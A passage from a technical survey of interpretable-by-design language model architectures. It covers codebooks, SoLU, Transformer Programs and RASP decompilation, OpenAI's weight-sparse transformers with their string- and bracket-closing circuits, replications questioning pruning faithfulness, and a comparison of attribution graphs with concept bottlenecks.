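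A code is either on or off, so researchers can read a component's output as a short list of active codes. Tamkin and colleagues add the codebooks to a pretrained model and then fine-tune it, which takes less compute than training from scratch.

They first tested the method on strings of digits generated by a machine with 100 states, where each state can lead to ten others. Individual codes detected particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping in the codes for a different state across the MLP layers made the model predict as if the machine were in that state. But the model that produced these precise codes used only one code per codebook, and it followed the machine's rules in 63.7% of transitions, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary model. A model with 128 codes per codebook reached 95.8%, but each of its hidden states is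 a much longer list of codes.

The largest model had 410 million parameters. The table shows how well it predicted Wikipedia articles with codebooks in different places.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410M | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160M | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, 100 codes per MLP | 3.03 | 42.5% |

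Tamkin and colleagues analysed and steered the version with eight codes per head, which performed no better than an ordinary model less than half its size. When they replaced all the active codes in certain heads with codes for football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

The codes have a causal effect, but their meanings can be hard to determine. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could fire on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. The codebooks also leave the weights dense, so a list of codes doesn't show how one layer's codes led to the next layer's.

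*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises the method for slowing the model down, departing from the standard architecture and relying mainly on qualitative evidence. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports more measurements for a related use of codebooks. On labelled datasets, between 60% and 76% of the tokens assigned to a code typically shared a label, which was better than chance. The word "entertainment" activated different codes in a negative and a positive film review, which suggests that codes can reflect context. At 60% to 76% agreement, though, many codes could still mix meanings.

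### SoLU: making neurons compete

SoLU, the softmax linear unit, changes only the activation function in the MLP. Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 to encourage each neuron to represent one thing. It multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

In a layer with four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a single strong neuron keeps almost all of its activation. The input (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so a weak pattern shared between two neurons loses nearly two thirds of its strength. This should penalize spreading a feature over several neurons.

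SoLU alone made models perform worse, so the researchers added a layer normalisation after it, which restored performance. But the normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns the two outputs into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1). These vectors have the same length, so the shared pattern reaches the next matrix at full strength, and the model can again use features spread thinly over many neurons.

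Tamkin and colleagues therefore worry that weakly active neurons may "smuggle" information between layers while the strongly active ones look interpretable. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations would miss this. The sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained in 2026 avoids this problem because its inactive neurons are exactly zero, which leaves no weak activations to carry hidden information.

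### Mixtures of experts: does routing explain anything?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices show which small MLPs processed each token, without further analysis. Gao and colleagues note that developers usually train routers to spread work evenly across experts, so the choices don't necessarily reflect meaning. There can also be few possible routes. A layer that sends each token to two of its eight experts has only 28, so tokens with very different meanings must share them. Two tokens on the same route can still get different outputs, because each expert computes a nonlinear function of the whole vector it receives.

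Routes are easier to interpret in some models, such as Apollo-MoE, which organises its experts by language family. Gao and colleagues also cite evidence that steering the routing can change a model's behaviour in predictable ways. But the route shows only which expert received a token, not what the expert did with it.

Designs from 2025 therefore change the experts as well:

- MoE-X uses ReLU inside each expert, which sets many neurons to exactly zero.
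- MONET and MxD use hundreds of thousands of very small experts, in the hope that each will handle a single feature. They build these from a compact set of shared parameters. Combining 500 components of one kind with 500 of another, for instance, would give 250,000 experts.

With so many experts, a route can be far more informative. But because the experts share parameters, editing one component would change every expert that uses it. Gao and colleagues add that a larger pool of experts makes training more sensitive to routing and may leave some experts largely unused. They list MONET among the designs tested only at small or moderate scale.

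In ordinary mixtures of experts, inneratom-ai found that routing accounts for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. Routing can narrow down what an expert needs to do, but researchers still have to explain how the expert does it.

### B-cos language models

B-cos networks change the basic operation of multiplying an input by a weight vector. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the input $x$ and the weights $w$, a B-cos unit computes

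$$\lVert x\rVert\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c).$$

With $B=1$, this is the usual dot product with a weight vector of length one. Raising $B$ reduces the output more for inputs that line up poorly with the weights. For inputs of length 10, cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give outputs of 9 and 3 when $B=1$, but 8.1 and 0.9 when $B=2$. Training therefore pushes the weights to align with the evidence for the right answer. For any single input, each unit multiplies a dot product by a number, so the layers combine into one linear map that shows how much each part of the input contributed.

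B-cos LMs (2025) apply this approach to pretrained language models through fine-tuning. The linear map summarises the computation without showing its steps, and it changes with every input, so it cannot be used to tell why one word made another more or less important. Gao and colleagues say the main drawbacks of this kind of design are reduced expressivity and less efficient training.

### RASP and Transformer Programs

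Transformer Programs turn an entire model into code. They build on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed to match what transformers can do. Its `select` operation compares positions and records which pairs meet a condition, like an attention pattern. Its `aggregate` operation averages the values at the selected positions, and other operations work on each position separately, like an MLP. In a notation close to RASP, an induction head takes two lines:

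```
prev = aggregate(select(key=position, query=position, key == query - 1), token)
next = aggregate(select(key=prev, query=token, key == query), token)
```

In the Zorvik example, the first line stores "Zorvik" at the position of "Tamsen". At the second "Zorvik", the second line finds that position and retrieves "Tamsen". *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that short RASP programs describe functions that are easy for transformers to represent. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that can turn such programs into transformer weights.

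Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, wanted to go from training data to a program. They constrain the transformer in three ways:

1. Each variable has its own section of the residual stream. A component adds a new section instead of adding to existing ones, so variables cannot overlap.
2. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and attends to a single token. A table determines which key value each query value looks for.
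3. Each MLP reads a few variables and works as a lookup table.

Gradient descent can't make these discrete choices directly, so training starts with probabilities over the options and gradually sharpens them until each choice is definite. The finished model converts into a Python program that gives the same outputs, and people can step through it with an ordinary debugger.

The programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks, but the inputs had at most 8 or 16 tokens. Accuracy fell on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting the programs trailed ordinary transformers by more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training, because they could write correct programs by hand that training failed to find. The programs did better than an ordinary transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences,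 scoring 76.1 against 70.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Both models were tiny and trained on about 14,000 sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a large language model would lose if it were built this way.

A program can also be hard to understand even when each line is readable. One that sorts up to eight symbols is about 300 lines long, not counting the weights of its final classifier. One of its heads checks for a 1 or a 4 and then makes that symbol more likely at certain positions. The program is a collection of such rules of thumb, very different from the sorting algorithm a person would write.

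### Shorter programs from stricter models

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) extended the framework to address its limits in expressivity and training. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) simplified the parts further. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of single numbers, each attention head copies one number from another position, and each small MLP usually reads only two numbers. An algorithm then searches for a formula that matches each MLP.

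One task is to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code contains untidy constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but multiplying it out and rounding gives

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t\,x_{t-1},$$

which is exactly right for zeros and ones. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. They reached 67% on a task called "div_3" and 2% on one about magnetic motion. Zhang and colleagues had also left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the success rate does not apply to algorithms in general.

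The experiments also show that models trained on the same data may learn different programs. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from a model that finds the larger of two numbers, it learned to do so with attention instead. The code from a model therefore shows only the method that model uses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up some expressivity for interpretability. They tested only relatively small models, and tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

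### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Recovering a program from a model with none of these constraints is harder. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trains a network on pairs of random RASP programs and the weights compiled from them. Unlike these compiled weights, the weights of a trained model may not correspond to any short program.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompile small GPT-2-style transformers that they trained in the standard way. The method is post-hoc, though its output looks like that of a Transformer Program. They first rewrite the model in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every path through the layers. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, but it can be very long. For the task of finding the most frequent character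 in a string, a one-layer model became 56 lines and a four-layer model became 16,201,616.

They then prune every part that has little effect on the output, much as Edge Pruning does, and replace the remaining matrices with simple conditions such as `key == query` where possible. Both models shrank to the same kind of three-line program, which counts the characters and picks the most common one.

Another program checks which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. It averages all the tokens so far, which gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts the string. The marker occurs once, so its proportion is one divided by the length. The program can therefore tell whether fewer than four brackets are open by comparing proportions instead of counting. A learned function still makes the comparison. Like other learned functions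 that have no simple replacement, it is opaque, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by testing it on 11 sample inputs.

In programs like these, a single `select` covers all positions and input lengths. A circuit for copying text would need edges from every earlier position, since the relevant token could be anywhere, and it would apply only to inputs of a certain length.

Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

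| Tasks | Models that handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Models that did not | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that some ordinary transformers learn short programs, and that such models tend to handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models they could not decompile rely on tangled rules of thumb. But the method also failed on five models that did handle longer inputs, so a short program may exist even when the method fails to find one. A model for brackets nested three deep failed because the linear replacement did not work for its layer normalisation, although models for depths of two, four and twelve did not have this problem. Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations also applies to any program that only just meets the 90% threshold.

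Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could reduce to a short program, because its training data is too varied. They think a model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they have not tested this. Their method so far works only on models that encode positions the way GPT-2 does, and most modern language models encode them differently.

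## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Backpacks and Transformer Programs change what a layer can compute. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) instead keeps most of the GPT-2 design and restricts how many connections the model can have. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI, which is separate from the team that wrote the survey of intrinsic interpretability, forced almost all the weights to be zero and then looked for circuits among the remaining connections.

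### Training with few connections

The models learn from Python code. After every training step, the software keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix has entries 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.05 and only two can be kept, 0.2 and −0.05 become zero. Weights at zero still receive updates, so one can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to replace another.

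All the weights can be nonzero at the start of training. The number allowed usually shrinks over the first half of the run, and in the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The limit also applies to token embeddings and biases, but not to a dense table that raises or lowers each possible next token's score based only on the current token. This table is easy to interpret, and it handles pairs like "Barack Obama" that would otherwise use up scarce nonzero weights.

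Limiting the number of nonzero weights should discourage the model from spreading a concept over many units. Suppose five neurons depend on whether the text is inside a string. If one channel (a single coordinate) of the residual stream carries this information, they need five connections to read it. If the information is spread over ten channels, they need 50. Using more neurons than necessary for a concept also wastes connections. Korznikov and colleagues instead limited how many neurons are active at once and left the weights dense. Gao and colleagues added a mild limit on activity to their limit on weights, allowing a quarter of the values at each point to be nonzero. They found that sparser weights also concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer channels.

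### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of Python code. In one, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it chooses whether to follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`. The correct choice depends on whether the program earlier defined the variable as a set or a string.

For each task, they search for the smallest circuit that performs it. The nodes are much smaller than whole heads and MLPs. Each is a single neuron, a single query, key or value channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node $i$ has an adjustable number $\tau_i$ that decides whether it stays:

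$$\tilde{x}_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0,\\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's normal value and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The target loss is 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

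The nodes are the same for every prompt and token position. The paper's first author lists this as a main advantage in a forum post with the same title as the paper (leogao, 2025). An attribution graph, by contrast, covers a single prompt.

### The circuit for closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps:

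1. The opening tokens `("` and `('` write to different residual channels. In the first MLP, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and responds to double quotes, while neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and responds to single quotes.
2. Both neurons write to the same two channels. Channel 985 rises for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string opened. Channel 460 rises for a double quote and falls for a single one, so its sign gives the type.
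3. Much later, head 82 in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query at the last token is a constant, so the keys alone decide where it attends. It finds the opening quote, skips the words in between and copies the type.
4. The head writes the result to channel 83. A positive value favours the closing token `")`, and a negative one favours `')`.

| Earlier token | Neuron 863 | Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 | Channel 460 |
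|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | active | inactive | positive | positive |
| `('` | inactive | active | positive | negative |
| Ordinary word | inactive | inactive | near zero | near zero |

Two of the nine edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, two lead into the head and one leads out of it. This account is much more detailed than a list of important heads because it includes every weight the circuit uses.

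Gao and colleagues also checked parts of the circuit outside the task. In ordinary training code, channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this channel as a good example and say that others are less clean. Fixing the head's query at one value throughout the training text raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the head's output did, so treating the query as constant is a reasonable simplification.

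The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. With so few edges to check, a researcher might be able to find such a circuit by reading the weights, without using prompts for the task, which nobody could do with a neuron that has thousands of edges.

### The circuit for counting brackets

A second task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it sits inside another list. Here the model has to keep track of how deeply it is nested:

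1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in head 125 of layer 2 adds them up. The result is high at each opening bracket.
2. That head's query is close to zero, so it attends evenly to all the tokens so far and averages this value over them. It writes the average to channel 1249, which serves as a measure of depth.
3. Head 80 in layer 4 turns the depth into a decision. Its query grows with the depth, but the tokens compete for its attention with a fixed score called an attention sink. In a flat list the sink takes nearly all the attention, and the head adds almost nothing. In a nested list the tokens win, and the head promotes `]]`.

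An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the value is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 everywhere else. After 20 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold between them separates nested lists from flat ones. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the same threshold classifies the nested list as flat.

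Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the unpruned model. As they lengthened a nested list to up to 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 shrank and the model began closing the list with `]`. They also predicted that stray brackets would cause the opposite mistake. When they put a comment containing an unmatched `[` before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. The attack also worked on dense models of similar capability, so it does not depend on sparse training.

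These are the paper's most convincing results because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues decompiled from an ordinary transformer also uses averages, but it avoids this mistake by comparing them with one another.

The description of the bracket circuit is less complete than the one for strings. To simplify it, the researchers left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, and rescaled two of the remaining values to compensate. They argue that the omitted parts were redundant. Layer 3, for instance, seemed mainly to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of layer 2's signal (plus a constant) raised the loss on training text by 0.0007, while removing the contribution entirely raised it by 0.004. The six channels they kept have 283 edges to the rest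 of the model, and the parts they left out have another 1,217, so this circuit would be hard to find from the weights alone.

They explained a third circuit only in outline. To record that `current` is a set, one head copies the variable's name onto the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find `set()` and copies the type forward. This resembles the two-step matching of an induction head.

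Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model that had the same loss on the training text. Averaged over the 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given level of task performance. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

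Part of the sixteenfold difference comes from how Gao and colleagues counted edges. Their search removes only nodes, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. In a dense model that is nearly every possible connection, including many that may hardly matter. A search that also removed edges would probably narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

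The models had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and up to 1.9 billion weights in total. With the total fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and improved predictions. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

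The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An H100 GPU can perform about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix usually prevent it from using the faster method. Training also computes gradients for all the weights, including those at zero. Gao and colleagues think that faster software would help, but that even specialised chips could not make these models as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that nobody will be able to train the most capable models this way, which is partly why they also tried linking sparse models to existing dense ones.

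The more realistic goal, according to leogao, is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That goal is still far off. The method stops producing readable models somewhere beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the existing sparse models' computation are also unexplained. In a reply to the forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could handle the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and suggest that people may need automated tools to understand them. They also say that some behaviour may have no simple description.

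### A replication that faulted the pruning

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the work using models trained on short, simple stories. The replication measured circuit size in nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. The main result partly held up, in that the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not describe what the full models were doing.

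One test used a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads "when Rita", followed by something Rita did, and should continue with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Training on stories would not reinforce this behaviour, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that typically gave the "right" word a probability above 95%. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, which is some reassurance, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour that was never trained. The search can evidently assemble a circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

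A pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task lost an important attention pattern, in which one head of the full model attends strongly from the last token back to the name. The circuit contained none of that head's query or key channels, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. GPT-2's three-edge circuit for the Mary-and-John task also appears to rely on a head that has lost its attention pattern.

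Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. One seemed to detect questions in the pruned circuit, which used it to choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the full model, the same node's value at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Another node was negative on women's names in the pruned circuit but positive on men's names in the full model. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would therefore have been wrong for the full model.

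The last test compared how the circuits and the full model generalise. Prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts, which shows that they used a rule the full model did not follow.

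One possible cause is the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream. A pruned circuit adds less to the stream, so normalisation magnifies what remains, and a few nodes that each contribute slightly towards the right answer can be enough to produce it. Holding the scaling factors at their values in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

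The replication set removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. The replication's author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though with about 100 nodes needed for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues say that even their own circuits, which use averages, would fail causal scrubbing, and that early attempts to replace the removed nodes with values from random training text were much less successful.

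The author concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The author proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning so that its circuits are faithful by that measure, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The author thinks causal scrubbing is a promising measure but may be too strict, and a commenter on the post suggested adversarial ablation. The replication casts more doubt on the sixteenfold figure than on the string and bracket circuits, because the figure depends entirely on pruning, while the researchers checked parts of those two circuits in the full model.

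Sheng and Fu found a related problem when comparing circuits across models (*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, 2026). They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple proofs, holding 0% to 90% of the weights at zero. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero appeared to use many of the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance. Their models are much less sparse than OpenAI's, so this is mainly a warning about how researchers compare circuits.

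### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to test sparse training is to study the weights of the model without pruning it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was trained on and not just one task.

Researchers set one weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text, and record where its predictions change most. A language model reads those places, with eight tokens of context on each side, and writes up to 100 short Python functions to identify them. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function checks whether the current word is `import` or `from`.

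To score a function $f$, they restore the weight only where $f$ is true, then only where it is false. If $\Delta$ is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere, and $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ are the rises that remain in the two cases, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\, 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

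Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0008, so the inverse recovery is 0.2. The score is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. The function must also be true at no more than half of all positions, because a function that was always true would recover all of the increase without describing anything. A function that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

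Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and the small dense model Pythia-70M. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. In the strictest test, a weight's average score over ten new samples of text had to be above the pass mark and reliably better than chance.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
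|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Replication, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the replication's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of describable weights was over six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. This evidence for sparse training does not depend on pruned circuits. The sparse model's advantage held when comparing weights with similar effects on the loss, and with each of four language models writing the descriptions, although the choice of language model changed the percentages by up to 30 percentage points.

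The headline figures differ between two abstracts for the same work. The workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models, which matches the test on one new sample. The full paper's abstract gives 12% to 31%, which matches none of the columns. On the strictest test, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no adequate description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this includes the zeros, which are easy to explain because they do nothing.

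Weights with larger effects were easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The weights that carry the opening quotes into neurons 863 and 2790 scored 0.99 and 0.98, though these are individual scores, not results of that test. These scores fit the string circuit well, and the method that produced them used no information about the task.

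Single weights can also reveal more than a neuron's overall label. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in the replication's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered", but only some of its input weights respond to those verbs. Others lower its activation for "thought" and "believed", and others respond to punctuation.

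Some failures may be due to the method rather than the weights. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back. A weight that depends on a quotation mark 50 tokens earlier, or on whether a phrase refers to a person, could have a clear role and still fail. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because its description covers when it matters but not what it contributes to the computation.

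## What each kind of trace tells its reader

Attribution graphs, concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse circuits all trace how a model reached an output, but they record different parts of the process. The differences are easiest to see when all three are applied to the same example, such as a model answering "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers have published an attribution graph for this example. The explanations below for the other two systems are reasoned illustrations, not published runs.

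### Three answers to one question

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a step through "Texas" as well as a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a reader learns that the model identified the state before naming the capital. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the units in each graph by their descriptions. In 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals, one group corresponded to the same kind of intermediate step. A group with the right label shows that the model represents the state. To show that the answer depends on it, researchers still have to change those units and check whether the answer changes, as they did when they swapped Texas for California in Haiku.

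Steerling-8B's concept module would return a list of contributions to each logit. Suppose its named concepts include "Texas" and "state capitals", and the list for two candidate answers looks like this:

| Source | "Austin" | "Houston" |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| "state capitals" | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 4.8 | 2.8 |

A reader could see from the table why the model scored Austin above Houston. "Texas" raises both cities' scores equally, and "state capitals" accounts for the whole gap of 2.0. Deleting "state capitals" would leave both cities at exactly 2.7.

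But the list could be identical in two models that computed the answer differently. One might identify Texas and then retrieve its capital. The other might retrieve "Austin" directly from "Dallas", and activate "Texas" only because both cities are in Texas. The module reads the hidden state after the last layer, when the answer has already been computed. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the module wouldn't distinguish the two models, because the "California" vector would presumably make "Sacramento" more likely in both. The swap in Haiku is better evidence because it happens earlier, and the rest of the model has to compute "Sacramento" from it.

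OpenAI trained its weight-sparse models on Python code, and they cannot answer this question. If a larger weight-sparse model could, it might write to a residual channel for Texas at the token "Dallas", and a head might copy that channel's value to the last token. There, a neuron that reads both "Texas" and "capital" would raise the logit of "Austin". Researchers could list every weight on this path, including the weights that make the head attend to "Dallas", which the Haiku graph omits.

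The neuron in this example needs three weights, two in and one out. A circuit for the whole task would need a similar neuron for each of the 50 states, or 150 weights, plus at least one more weight for every city the model has learned. A tight limit on weights might also make the model more likely to learn the two-step route, since it can reuse one set of links from cities to states for every question about a state. Finding that route in a sparse model would therefore be weak evidence that an ordinary model uses it.

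### The traces side by side

| | Attribution graph | Steerling-8B's concept module | Weight-sparse circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Learned features, usually in groups | 33,732 named and 101,196 unnamed concepts | Neurons, channels and single weights |
| Intermediate steps | Yes, with gaps | No | Yes |
| Scope | One prompt | Any output, one at a time | All prompts for one task |
| Exactness | Exact in a substitute model, approximate in the original | Exact for each logit | Exact weights, but pruning changes the computation |
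| Left unexplained | 39% of influence in one example | 10.7%, plus whatever the unnamed concepts mean | Everything outside the task |
| Analyst's choices | Features, pruning, grouping | Concept list and labels, fixed before training | Task, target loss, ablation |
| Largest model | Claude 3.5 Haiku; 14 billion parameters among open models | 8 billion parameters | 14.8 million nonzero weights |

The percentages in the table measure different things. Steerling-8B's 10.7% is the residual's share of a single step, from the last hidden state to the logits. An attribution graph traces influence through many steps, and the losses compound. If features carried 90% of the influence at each of four steps, they would carry only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, through all four. The concept module's lower figure therefore doesn't show that it explains more of the computation.

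The traces also differ in how far they apply beyond a single prompt. Steerling-8B computes a new list of concepts for each output, but each concept's vector is fixed, so a reader can look up in advance which words "Texas" promotes. A sparse model's weights are also fixed. Most edges in an attribution graph depend on the attention patterns for that prompt, so it is risky to apply a conclusion from the Dallas prompt to the Oakland prompt without drawing a second graph.

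The analyst has the most freedom with post-hoc traces. Arora and colleagues note that circuit-finding methods differ in their units, in how they measure a unit's importance and in the shortcuts that make the computation feasible. People then decide how to group the remaining units. Patel and colleagues report that their automatic groups are as interpretable as human-made ones, according to automated measures. Automation makes the grouping easier to repeat but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

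Guide Labs made the equivalent choices before it trained Steerling-8B, so everyone who requests the contributions to an output gets the same list. This helps auditors reproduce each other's findings. The choices still affect the explanation. If the designers had listed "Texan cities" instead of "Texas", the model might have divided the same logit differently.

### Exact sums and causal tests

Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc tools share a structural weakness, because nobody trained the model to make their explanations valid ways of intervening on it. A probe, for instance, can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. A concept bottleneck avoids this weakness because the model computes its output from the numbers in the bottleneck.

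The names can still be wrong, and showing that they are right takes separate checks. If someone shuffled Steerling-8B's 33,732 concept names at random and "Texas" became "sourdough baking", every contribution would stay the same, and so would the coverage of 89.3%. Deleting "sourdough baking" would still lower the logit of "Austin" by exactly the predicted 1.4. Nobody expects an error this large, because training ties the concepts to labelled text, but these measures would also miss leakage.

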